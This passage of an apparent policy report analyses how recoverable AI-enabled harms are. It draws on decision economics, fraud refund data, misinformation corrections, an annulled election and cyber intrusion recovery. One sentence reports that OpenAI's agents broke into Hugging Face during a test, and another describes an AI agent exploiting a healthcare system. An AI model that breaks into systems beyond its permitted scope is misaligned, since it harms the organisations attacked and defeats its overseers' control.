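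The result depends mainly on the third assumption, which is often false. A reviewer can sometimes stop an irreversible action before it takes effect. Nagaraj and Lee accept this and say that if the reviewer succeeds with probability q, the lower limit on the loss is multiplied by 1 − q. If the reviewer blocks 90 per cent of such actions, the limit drops to about US$3,000, which is still too high. If the reviewer blocks 95 per cent, it drops to about US$1,500, and the theorem no longer proves that the company needs prevention.

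Nagaraj and Lee's definition of prevention includes sending an irreversible action down a separate path that has its own authorisation and no AI agent on it. A company that makes a person approve every large payment might call this human review, but it could count as prevention in the theorem.

### The price of fixing things after they fail

If N failures each cost L before engineers find and fix the cause, the total cost is N × L. Twenty failures at US$1 million each cost US$20 million, which may well be cheaper than trying to foresee every fault. N depends on how much people learn from each failure. If investigators have a one-in-four chance of finding the cause each time, they will need four failures on average.

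By this formula, a thousand losses of US$1 million cost the same as one loss of US$1 billion. A company with US$100 million in reserve could survive the thousand losses if they came slowly enough for it to earn the money back, but the single loss would bankrupt it. Fix-after-failure therefore fails when a single L exceeds the victim's capacity to recover, or when smaller losses come faster than the victim can recover from them.

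Early failures can be a poor guide to later ones. If each failure does twice as much harm as the one before, ten failures together do 1,023 times as much harm as the first. The tenth alone does 512 times as much, so a strategy that worked for the first nine could fail on the tenth.

Many AI agents can also fail at once when they depend on the same model. Nagaraj and Lee simulated how much protection a company needs against its worst recoverable financial losses. For one agent, the amount was US$2,245. In a fleet of 256 agents that failed independently, it fell to US$153 per agent, because the losses of a few agents were averaged over the whole fleet. With 256 agents on one shared model, it fell only to US$782 per agent, because their failures tended to coincide. Someone who estimates L from a single agent's failure could badly underestimate the cost of a flaw in a shared model.

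### How small risks add up

If a harm has a probability p of occurring each year, and the years are independent, the probability that it occurs at least once in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An event with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has about a 39 per cent chance of happening at least once in 50 years, and about 63 per cent in a century. If the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent, the chance over 50 years is about 5 per cent.

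If a harm is recoverable, people can plan for a 1 per cent yearly risk, which means one failure per century on average. They can't plan for repeated failures when the harm is single-shot, so they have to get through the whole period without any. If the yearly risk stays constant, however small it is, their chance of doing so keeps falling over time. But if they halve a 1 per cent yearly risk every ten years, the total risk never goes above about 18 per cent.

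Risk adds up with heavy use, as it does over many years. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, review alone could not bring the probability of an irreversible catastrophe below about 0.066 per cent per session. At a million sessions a year, that rate would produce about 660 catastrophes a year.

### When it pays to wait

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate article that year, described what is called the irreversibility effect. They showed that when more information is on its way, it can be worth delaying an irreversible project even if its average benefits exceed its average costs. A typical case is wild land that a developer can build on now or later. Building now rules out preserving the land later, while preserving it now leaves both choices open.

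The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI model. Suppose a released model earns 10 in each of two periods if it is safe. With probability 0.2 it is harmful, in which case it earns 10 in the first period and loses 60 in the second. After the first period, the developer learns whether the model is safe, even if it hasn't released it.

| Choice | Result if safe (80 per cent) | Result if harmful (20 per cent) | Average |
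|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, can withdraw | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 18 |
| Release now, cannot withdraw | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 − 60 = −50 | 6 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 | 8 |

The developer should release the model at once if it can withdraw it later, and wait if it cannot. Waiting gives up a guaranteed 10 in the first period but avoids a 20 per cent chance of losing 60, which is an average loss of 12. An analyst who compared only releasing now with never releasing would wrongly choose to release, because releasing is worth 6 on average and never releasing is worth 0. An irreversible release would be better than waiting only if the probability of harm were below one in six.

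If the developer instead learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same 20 per cent risk in the second period. A release would then lose 4 on average, so it never releases. Waiting is therefore worth 0, and the irreversible release, worth 6, is better. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that the option to postpone has value only because people expect to learn while they wait. He measures it as the value of waiting with the new information minus the value of waiting without it, which is 8 here.

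The irreversible release has the better average outcome, a net gain of 6, but one in five such releases ends with a net loss of 50. If nobody could recover from a loss that large, the better average would be a poor reason to go ahead.

Waiting can also do damage. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives climate policy as an example. Governments that wait for better science avoid spending money they can't get back, but the planet keeps warming, and that may be irreversible too. In the AI model example, waiting is better by only 2, so the developer should release the model if the delay would do more harm than that, perhaps because people would go without a useful defence.

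Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved the irreversibility effect for cases where the choice is all-or-nothing or the benefits rise in proportion to the investment. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

### Learning by waiting or by using

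Whether to wait therefore depends on where the information comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a new technology's dangers as time passes, however few people use it, and that some industries will be unable to switch back if it proves harmful. Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up once it is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. A faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption, because the damage it could do grows with its capabilities.

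Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption about learning. In his model, the probability that people discover a harm in the first period equals the level of adoption, so they learn nothing from a technology that nobody uses. This changes how much risk they should accept. Take a benefit of 10 and a possible damage of 70 in each period, so that a harmful technology loses 60 overall, and give both periods equal weight. Gans's payoff formulas then give these limits:

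| What people can learn and do | Full adoption at once is best if the probability of harm is below |
|---|---|
| They learn nothing | 14 per cent |
| They learn through use and can withdraw | 25 per cent |
| They learn through use but cannot withdraw | 8 per cent |

(The 2024 manuscript prints the limit for withdrawable adoption with a sign error, which would make it 33 per cent.)

Learning through use justifies taking more risk when people can act on what they learn. If they cannot withdraw, they discover the harm from full adoption too late to avoid it, and above 8 per cent they should start with partial adoption or none.

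A partial release can capture much of the benefit of waiting, but only if it reveals the harm. Suppose the developer of the model that earns 10 or costs 60 gives a tenth of its users copies that it cannot recall. If this always reveals a harmful model, the trial is worth 7.8 on average, almost as much as waiting for free information. But if the trial has only a one-in-ten chance of revealing the harm, as in Gans's model, then a trial that reveals nothing lowers the probability of harm only from 20 to about 18 per cent. That is still too high to justify releasing the model to everyone else, so the trial is worth only 0.6. A few thousand users may soon run into a common fault, but they are unlikely to include the one person in a million who would use the model to cause a catastrophe.

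## How much of the damage from AI-enabled fraud and false content can be undone?

Among AI-enabled harms, fraud has the best records of what victims get back, because banks log both payments and refunds. But a refund can be money recovered from the thief or paid by someone else. Nobody keeps comparable records for false content, so researchers have to measure beliefs instead.

### Following one payment

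The fraudsters in the Singapore deepfake case described earlier spent two days preparing the finance director. On 24 March 2025 one of them contacted him on WhatsApp, posing as the company's chief financial officer. Another claimed to be a lawyer, stressed secrecy and had him sign a non-disclosure agreement. A person who has promised silence is less likely to check with a colleague, which is the quickest way to discover this kind of fraud.

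The victim raised the alarm a day after paying. By then, the fraudsters had moved nearly all the money to Hong Kong through a local money mule account (one that criminals use to move stolen money). The Anti-Scam Centre of the Singapore Police Force traced it and asked its counterpart in Hong Kong for help. The money was still in bank accounts that the two forces could freeze.

The engineering firm Arup discovered a similar fraud much later. In January 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office joined a video call with what he took to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. He made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, according to the South China Morning Post. Fortune (2024) reported that the transfers totalled HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) and that he realised what had happened only after checking with head office in the UK. All 15 payments had gone through by the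 time police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

Arup said that the fraud had not affected its financial stability or its operations. The company could therefore recover even if nobody found the money, but a family that lost its savings might not. Fraudsters still use deepfake video calls. The Star's *Victim loses at least S$4.9mil in scam involving deepfakes* (2026) describes a Zoom call with a fake prime minister of Singapore.

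### What the FBI manages to freeze

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center asked banks and foreign police to freeze money in 3,900 cases. They froze US$679 million of the US$1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal, or 58 per cent, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The rate for domestic cases was 61 per cent. Subtracting those cases from the totals leaves 326 international ones, with a rate of about 52 per cent.

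These are some of the most recoverable cases. The frozen money equals less than 4 per cent of the US$17.7 billion in cyber-enabled fraud losses reported to the centre that year. The team can freeze a payment only if it has the transaction details while a bank still holds the money. After a freeze, someone still has to establish who owns what is left, because several victims may have paid into the same account.

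An early report can protect other people, too. In March 2025 an older person in Missouri who was buying a property sent over US$1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the FBI had it frozen. The account's owner turned out to be the victim of another scam and had been told to send US$1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later a city government in Oregon sent more than US$6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the payment, and the city's bank recalled it.

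A cloned voice makes a fraud more convincing, but it does not change how a bank recalls the payment. The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of US$893 million. Investment scams accounted for US$632 million of this. Business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate a company's executives or suppliers, accounted for only US$30 million. These figures are probably too low, since the FBI warns that many victims do not realise AI was involved.

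### Refunds in the UK

Since October 2024, payment firms in the UK have had to refund victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into approving a transfer. Individuals, very small businesses and small charities can get back up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost, and the victim gets the refund whether or not the money is recovered. Phoebe Seers, a Reuters journalist, reported in 2026 that no other country requires this.

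The share of money the scheme returns to victims depends on which losses are counted. The UK's payments regulator reported in July 2026 that victims had got back 88 per cent of their money, counting only claims that firms had accepted as eligible, at least in part. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, counts all confirmed scams that victims claimed for and puts the figure at 65 per cent. *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade association, UK Finance, includes international payments and large companies. The association's newest figures appear in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

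| Source | Period | Losses counted | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSR | October 2024 to March 2026 | Eligible claims only | 88 per cent |
| Frontier Economics | January to September 2025 | All confirmed claims at 17 firms | 65 per cent |
| UK Finance | 2025 | A wider range of payments and victims | 61 per cent (£354 million of £576 million) |
| Business Quarter | First half of 2026 | The same wider range | 65 per cent (£206 million of £316 million) |

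Frontier Economics' figure of 65 per cent is the best guide to the scheme's effect, because it can be compared with 54 per cent before the rules. The increase is modest because many large banks already gave refunds under a voluntary code.

Much of the money returned to fraud victims is compensation from their banks. UK Finance counts money as "returned" whether a bank paid the refund itself or recovered the funds from the criminal's account, so we cannot tell from its figures how much the thieves kept. When a bank pays, the loss moves to its shareholders and customers, who can usually absorb it. At most of the firms that Frontier Economics examined, annual refunds fell or rose by less than 0.5 per cent of revenue, though at one the rise was 2.6 per cent.

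Making banks pay also gives them a reason to stop fraud earlier. Frontier Economics estimates that APP fraud losses have fallen by £73 million a year, with nearly 35,000 fewer scams. The banks' figures show losses rising by 19 per cent in 2025 and by another 22 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. The figures differ partly because Frontier Economics counted domestic scams by payment date and left out those that took more than six months to report. UK Finance objects that payment dates alone give an incomplete picture. Criminals may also have moved to payments the scheme does not cover, such as international transfers, where losses rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025.

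The share returned varies widely by type of scam. In 2025 it was 80 per cent when criminals had posed as the police or a bank, 67 per cent for romance scams, 48 per cent for investment scams and only 20 per cent when criminals had posed as a chief executive. The victims of chief executive impersonation are mostly businesses, and the scheme covers only very small ones. This type of fraud is rare in the UK, where banks recorded 197 cases and £5.6 million in losses, less than half the previous year's total.

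### Slow discovery and cryptocurrency

Investment scams are hard to undo partly because victims take so long to notice them. Fraudsters show people fake profits on a fake trading site, so a victim may suspect nothing until they try to withdraw money. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78 per cent of them did not know they were being defrauded until the FBI told them.

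Cryptocurrency makes recovery harder even when the victim reports quickly. Banks can hold a transfer or ask for the money back, but no bank can cancel a cryptocurrency transfer once the network has confirmed it. Transfers are recorded on a shared ledger, so investigators can often follow the coins from one address to the next. To freeze the coins, they generally have to wait until the thief moves them to an exchange that cooperates, unless the token's issuer can block them.

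Refund schemes may not help either. The UK's rules exclude cryptocurrency transactions, card payments and international transfers, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. Victims often move money from their bank to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange, then send coins from there to the criminal. The bank can treat the first transfer as a payment to the victim's own account, which the scheme does not cover if the victim controlled that account. Frontier Economics found that firms disagree about what control means when a fraudster directed every step.

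About 74 per cent of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI involved cryptocurrency, so recovery rates for bank transfers are a poor guide to how much of the known losses from AI-enabled fraud can be recovered. Some criminals also target victims who hope to get their money back, by posing as officials or law firms that recover stolen cryptocurrency. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about these recovery scams in 2025.

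### What a correction undoes

People often keep using a claim in their reasoning after learning that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a standard experiment, participants read that a warehouse fire began near a cupboard full of paint and gas cylinders. They later read that the cupboard was empty. Many remember the correction but still mention the paint when asked why there was so much smoke.

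False claims have only a small effect on average after they are corrected. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (2020), by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of r = −0.05, where zero would mean that corrections removed the whole effect of the false claim. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and corresponds to about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in people's answers.

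Participants in these studies all received the correction, usually within minutes. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when they came after a delay, when people had seen the claim repeatedly, or when the claim had come from a source they trusted. A fake video that spreads among friends for a day before anyone debunks it may meet all three conditions.

Video may also be harder to discount than text. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many participants who had received a specific warning and believed the video was fake still relied on it when judging the person's guilt.

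Outside the laboratory, most corrections arrive late. On the social network X, users can propose a Community Note, which appears under a post once people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, studied about 40,000 posts for which users had proposed notes. After a note appeared, a post gained about 46 per cent fewer reposts than it otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12 per cent, which implies that roughly three quarters of the reposting happened before the note appeared.

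Publishing a note sooner would therefore do more good than writing it better. The same delay limits OpenAI's plan to deal with manipulation mainly by monitoring after a model's release.

### Advertisements before an election

A voter who learns after election day that a political claim was false cannot vote again, so a correction must come before then to affect the vote. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns and their allies spent US$187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) reports this figure, which comes from Poynter, a journalism institute.

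The sum measures how common the technique has become, but not how much harm it did. Some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, while one advertisement showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue he never gave. By 11 October, researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 per cent did not disclose it. Labelling such videos would be only a partial remedy if people rely on videos they know to be fake, as they did in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments.

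### Running an election again

Romania went much further than issuing a correction when its Constitutional Court annulled the whole presidential election on 6 December 2024, two days before the runoff and with Romanians abroad already voting. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent with little support in most polls, had come first in the opening round on 24 November with about 23 per cent of the vote.

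The court cited undeclared campaign funding and the opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence. Two days earlier, the president had declassified intelligence documents describing payments to influencers and about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote. The documents were evidence of a coordinated campaign, but the court did not identify a deepfake or any other AI-made item that had misled voters, or estimate how many votes AI had changed. The case is therefore better evidence about undoing an election than about AI's power to swing one.

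Later information made it harder to say who was responsible. The Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that tax officials had traced a payment by the rival National Liberal Party to one of the TikTok campaigns that helped Georgescu. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul an election based on classified intelligence alone.

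Romanians voted again in May 2025, and Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won the runoff with about 54 per cent. The rerun gave the country a president with a full mandate again, but it did not restore the earlier contest. The authorities had discarded more than nine million votes and barred Georgescu from standing. The outgoing president, Klaus Iohannis, stayed in office beyond his term, then resigned in February under threat of impeachment, leaving an interim president in charge until the new vote. Another vote also could not settle the new grievance of voters who believed that the court had stolen the first election.

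Courts can annul an election only rarely. They need evidence, within days or weeks, that is strong enough to persuade the losing side, and judges who are willing to overrule millions of voters. If courts annulled elections whenever someone ran a deceptive campaign, anyone could get an election annulled by running such a campaign.

### Intimate images and surviving copies

The main remedy for sexual images made with AI is removal. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms that host users' content to remove a non-consensual intimate image, real or AI-made, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. These requirements have applied since May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces them.

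Platforms can find copies by matching digital fingerprints. StopNCII, a service run by the British charity SWGfL, works like this:

1. The victim selects the image on their own phone or computer.
2. Software there reduces the image to a short code, called a hash, and the image itself never leaves the device.
3. The service sends the hash to participating companies.
4. Each company compares it with the hashes of images on its platform and reviews any matches.

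One common method, PDQ, records an image's broad pattern of light and dark as a hash of 256 bits (ones and zeros). The recommended rule treats two images as a match if at most 31 bits differ. A copy therefore usually still matches after resizing or compression, but heavy cropping can prevent a match. An abuser can also generate a new fake from the same holiday photograph, and its hash will be different.

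Fingerprints help only on platforms that use them, so they miss copies on private drives, on sites that refuse to cooperate and in most encrypted chats. Even if a platform removes every copy it hosts, someone may post the image again years later. The victim cannot find out whether the last copy is gone. The harm is therefore irreversible for the victim, though society recovers.

### How well the label "recoverable" holds up

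High volume reduces the share of damage that can be repaired, because each freeze, refund or takedown needs some attention. When AI makes a harm easy to repeat, a repair process that works for one victim may therefore fail for most of them. The FBI tried to freeze money 3,900 times in a year with more than 450,000 complaints about cyber-enabled fraud. Reviewers can fall behind image generators even more easily. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the AI system built into X, produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026.

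Recovery also varies widely between victims, which averages do not show. In a survey for the PSR, more than a third of victims said they had got nothing back. About half of those had never asked, mostly because they did not know they could. The share refunded ranged from 21 to 94 per cent depending on where people banked, although Frontier Economics warns that some of this variation reflects differences in record-keeping. In the US, banks froze about 50 per cent of the money in cases involving people aged 60 or over, compared with 58 per cent overall. Refunds also cannot undo a suicide, and in 2025 FBI staff referred 38 victims of cryptocurrency fraud to specialists for suicide intervention.

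Refunds do not restore trust either. In survey data analysed by Frontier Economics, 49 per cent of APP fraud victims trusted other people less afterwards, and 21 per cent felt depressed or anxious. Only 15 per cent reported no long-term effect. Such harms are small in any single case but can add up across a society.

Fake videos can reduce trust even among people who are not fooled. For *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed a deepfake of Barack Obama to a representative sample of 2,005 people in the UK. Deceptive versions of the video left more people uncertain about what they had seen, without making more of them believe it. The uncertain viewers reported less trust in news on social media. The researchers measured trust immediately after the viewing, so the study doesn't show how long the distrust lasts or whether repeated exposure makes it worse.

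Politicians can exploit this uncertainty by dismissing true reports as fake. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the tactic on more than 15,000 American adults in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). False denials won back some support when the scandal was reported in text, but generally not when it was shown on video. They ran the experiments between 2020 and 2022, before convincing fake video became easy to make, so false denials of video evidence may work better now.

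## When can society recover from AI-enabled cyber intrusions?

How far an organisation can recover from a cyber intrusion depends first on what the intruder damaged. Security specialists distinguish three properties of data and systems: availability (people can use them when they need to), integrity (nobody has altered them without permission) and confidentiality (only authorised people have seen them).

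| Property | Example of a loss | What restores it | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Criminals scramble a factory's files | Backups and working equipment | Output during the outage |
| Integrity | An intruder alters test results in a hospital's records | A copy known to predate the change | The effects of decisions based on false results |
| Confidentiality | An intruder copies patients' records | Nothing | The secret |

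Integrity is harder to restore than availability because a backup program copies all the data, including an intruder's changes. If a hospital keeps 30 days of backups and discovers tampering with test results 60 days after it began, every copy it holds contains false results. The hospital then needs a separate record, such as the laboratory's own files, and doctors cannot safely rely on any entry until the hospital has worked out which ones are false.

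Change Healthcare, an American company that processes insurance claims, lost availability and confidentiality in an attack in February 2024. Many clinics and pharmacies could not get claims paid for weeks, and its owner, UnitedHealth, lent healthcare providers about US$9 billion while it rebuilt the systems. The intruders also copied data on about 193 million people. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of US$22 million, but a second criminal group then said it held the data and demanded more money. A thief who promises to delete stolen data cannot prove that no other copy exists, which is also part of the problem with stolen model weights.

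A victim can change a stolen password but not a fingerprint. In 2015 the US government's personnel office announced that intruders had taken the fingerprints of 5.6 million people.

### From detection to repair

Responding to an intrusion usually involves five steps:

1. **Detection:** someone notices the intruder, often through an unusual login or a ransom note.
2. **Isolation:** responders disconnect affected machines and block stolen accounts, so that the intruder can go no further.
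3. **Removal:** they find and delete whatever the intruder left behind, including any hidden way back in.
4. **Restoration:** they rebuild systems from clean copies, starting with the most essential.
5. **Patching:** they fix the weakness that let the intruder in, ideally before reconnecting anything to the internet.

Responders who restore systems while an intruder still has access may have to restore them again, because the intruder can damage the rebuilt systems. But disconnecting a machine to isolate it makes it unavailable, even if nobody has harmed it.

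Published figures for how long intrusions go undetected differ widely. *M-Trends 2025*, from the security company Mandiant, reports that intruders had been inside a network for a median of 11 days before anyone noticed. The median was five days when the criminals announced themselves, usually with a ransom demand, and 26 days when another outsider, such as the police, alerted the victim. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* gives a mean of 181 days to identify a breach and another 60 to contain it. IBM's figure for detection may be higher partly because a few very slow discoveries can raise a mean, and partly because IBM studied only data breaches, in which systems often keep working and nobody sees anything wrong.

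Estimates of recovery time depend on what counts as recovery. In *The State of Ransomware 2025*, a survey by the security company Sophos, 53 per cent of ransomware victims said they had fully recovered within a week, while 18 per cent needed more than a month. IBM uses a stricter definition that includes regaining customers' confidence and meeting legal obligations. In its study, 35 per cent of organisations had fully recovered, and about three quarters of those had taken more than 100 days.

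### The Jaguar Land Rover outage

At the start of September 2025, the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shut down its computer systems to contain an intrusion. It built no cars for about five weeks, began a phased restart on 8 October and returned to normal production in mid-November. No public account attributes the attack to AI, but the case shows how much damage a long outage can do.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber events, estimated that the cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) cost the UK £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and affected more than 5,000 organisations. JLR bore over half of the loss, and much of the rest fell on suppliers and dealers whose own systems were working normally. Small suppliers had less money to fall back on than JLR, and the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR to support the suppliers.

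JLR recovered its production and could build some of the missing cars later. In December it told staff that the intruders had taken payroll data, which it could not make secret again.

### What changed in the autumn of 2026

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, posted on 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools, originally made for testing a client's defences, with cheap open-weight models or illicitly resold access to other models. According to the NCSC, these tools work faster than a human attacker, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The effects on victims ranged from outages to compromised systems (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking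 rise in AI-assisted hacks*). An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that an AI agent with very basic instructions had found and exploited a weakness at a healthcare organisation in Argentina within 90 minutes.

According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate in October was more than seven times higher. Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI, but the count does not show how many did, or how serious the breaches were.

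On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI to target critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, as a presidential order requires. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not identify the attackers or name the American agencies they had targeted. All these reports concern people who use AI to attack, whereas in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

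AI-enabled attacks are faster, but the NCSC found no new weaknesses among those they exploit, and wrote that good security practice can prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. The current tools also produce a lot of suspicious network traffic, which makes them easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier. This is encouraging, but the NCSC can only describe attacks that somebody noticed, so quieter ones may be missing from its sample. Many organisations have also neglected the same basic precautions for decades.

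If an AI agent can break in within 90 minutes, a detection delay of 11 days is far too long. Even after an alarm, a human response may be too slow, so the FBI advises organisations to let software block stolen accounts and isolate affected machines, and have people review the decision afterwards. Some alarms will be false and interrupt legitimate work. Accepting some of them makes sense because staff can reconnect a machine in minutes but can't take back a file that an intruder has copied. The case for automatic blocking is weaker in a hospital or a power station, where even a brief interruption can do permanent harm.

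### Does finding flaws faster help attackers or defenders?

An attacker can use a newly found flaw at once, but a defender has to write and distribute a fix, which every organisation that uses the software then has to install. Suppose attackers used to need 60 days after a fix came out to work out how to exploit the flaw. A company that installed fixes within 30 days was safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the same company is exposed for up to 29 days, even though it installs fixes as quickly as before.

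David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that mistakes hurt defenders more. An attacker's agent can fail and try again, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a company's network has itself caused an outage. The NCSC has set out a plan for AI agents that detect and contain breaches in real time, but Futurescot describes this plan as a vision for the future.

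The attackers' tools are also improving quickly. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had planted no flaw in it for them to find. The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours.

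Defenders can point to the number of flaws they are now fixing. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in early November that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws, although the NCSC described the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks only three weeks later.

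Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles and protects a large share of internet traffic, expects AI eventually to find all the old flaws in existing software. In *‘This isn’t over’* (Nolan, 2026), he predicts "two years of pretty scary disclosures" before then. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), compares the process to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush.

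The optimistic view depends on somebody maintaining the software and users installing the fixes. Factories and hospitals run many old machines that no longer get updates, so a newly discovered flaw in one of them helps only attackers. Developers also keep writing new code, so flaws will run out only if developers add fewer than they remove.

Rapid patching also brings risks. American officials attributed most of a series of outages in autumn 2026 to technical faults rather than attacks. Johnson reports that some of the outages appear to have come partly from widespread patching of flaws that AI had found. The Record reported that the NCSC had told organisations to prepare for such a "patch wave". An organisation that installs every fix within hours has less time to check that each one works, so it will need a quick way to undo a bad update.

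### When recovery fails

Ordinary backups fail when an intruder can reach them, and keeping a backup permanently disconnected prevents this. In a 2024 survey by Sophos, 94 per cent of ransomware victims said the attackers had gone after their backups, and 57 per cent of those attempts succeeded. In August 2023 attackers encrypted the servers of CloudNordic, a Danish hosting company, along with its primary and secondary backups, and most of its customers lost all their data there. The shipping company Maersk came close to a similar loss in 2017, when a destructive program called NotPetya spread through its network. Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, but only because a power cut in Ghana had happened to take offline a machine holding the one surviving copy of a crucial directory.

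Damaged equipment takes longer to replace than data. Attackers can cause physical damage through software, as the Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010, is thought to have done when it destroyed about 1,000 uranium centrifuges in Iran. When intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers could restore it within hours by operating switches by hand because the heavy equipment still worked. The research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a new large power transformer at 128 weeks in 2025. An attack that destroyed dozens of them at once could leave a region short of power for years, but no publicly known cyberattack has done this.

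A shortage of responders would slow many small recoveries. If a country's specialists can finish two recoveries a day and five new victims ask for help each day, 90 organisations will be waiting after a month. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in May 2022, after ransomware had hit nearly 30 public bodies, and received help from abroad. Foreign help would be scarcer if many countries had emergencies at the same time. The rise in Japanese breach reports shows that the number of victims can jump within months, much faster than anyone can train new specialists.

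Services that depend on one another can fail together even without an attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying hospital appointments. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, but recovery was fairly quick because the fix was known within hours and the data was undamaged. An attack on both electricity and telecommunications would be worse, because engineers need to talk to each other to restart a power network, and telephone masts usually have batteries for only a few hours.

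In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC says it expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. In late 2026, it and the FBI mostly described less severe harms: intrusions, stolen data and outages. Society can recover from these as long as organisations can repair the damage as fast as it occurs. But in 2025 King's College Hospital in London said that a long wait for a blood test, caused by a 2024 ransomware attack on its laboratory provider, had contributed to a patient's death.

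### A flaw found before anyone relied on it

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message or a software update. Its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers, which may one day break the signatures in use now. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher found an attack in July 2026 that effectively halves its key strength. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model needed 60 hours and about US$100,000 in usage costs.

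Key strength is an exponent, so halving it means an attacker who needed 2^128 steps would now need 2^64, fewer by a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Fixing the problem after the failure worked almost perfectly here because the failure happened during a review. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so there were no keys to replace and no victims.

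If the HAWK signature scheme had already been in use, its users could still have switched to another scheme and re-signed their documents. They would have had to deal with any forgeries made in the meantime and with devices that cannot accept a new scheme. A broken signature scheme lets attackers forge messages, but it does not reveal anyone's old secrets.

### Encrypted data that someone has already copied

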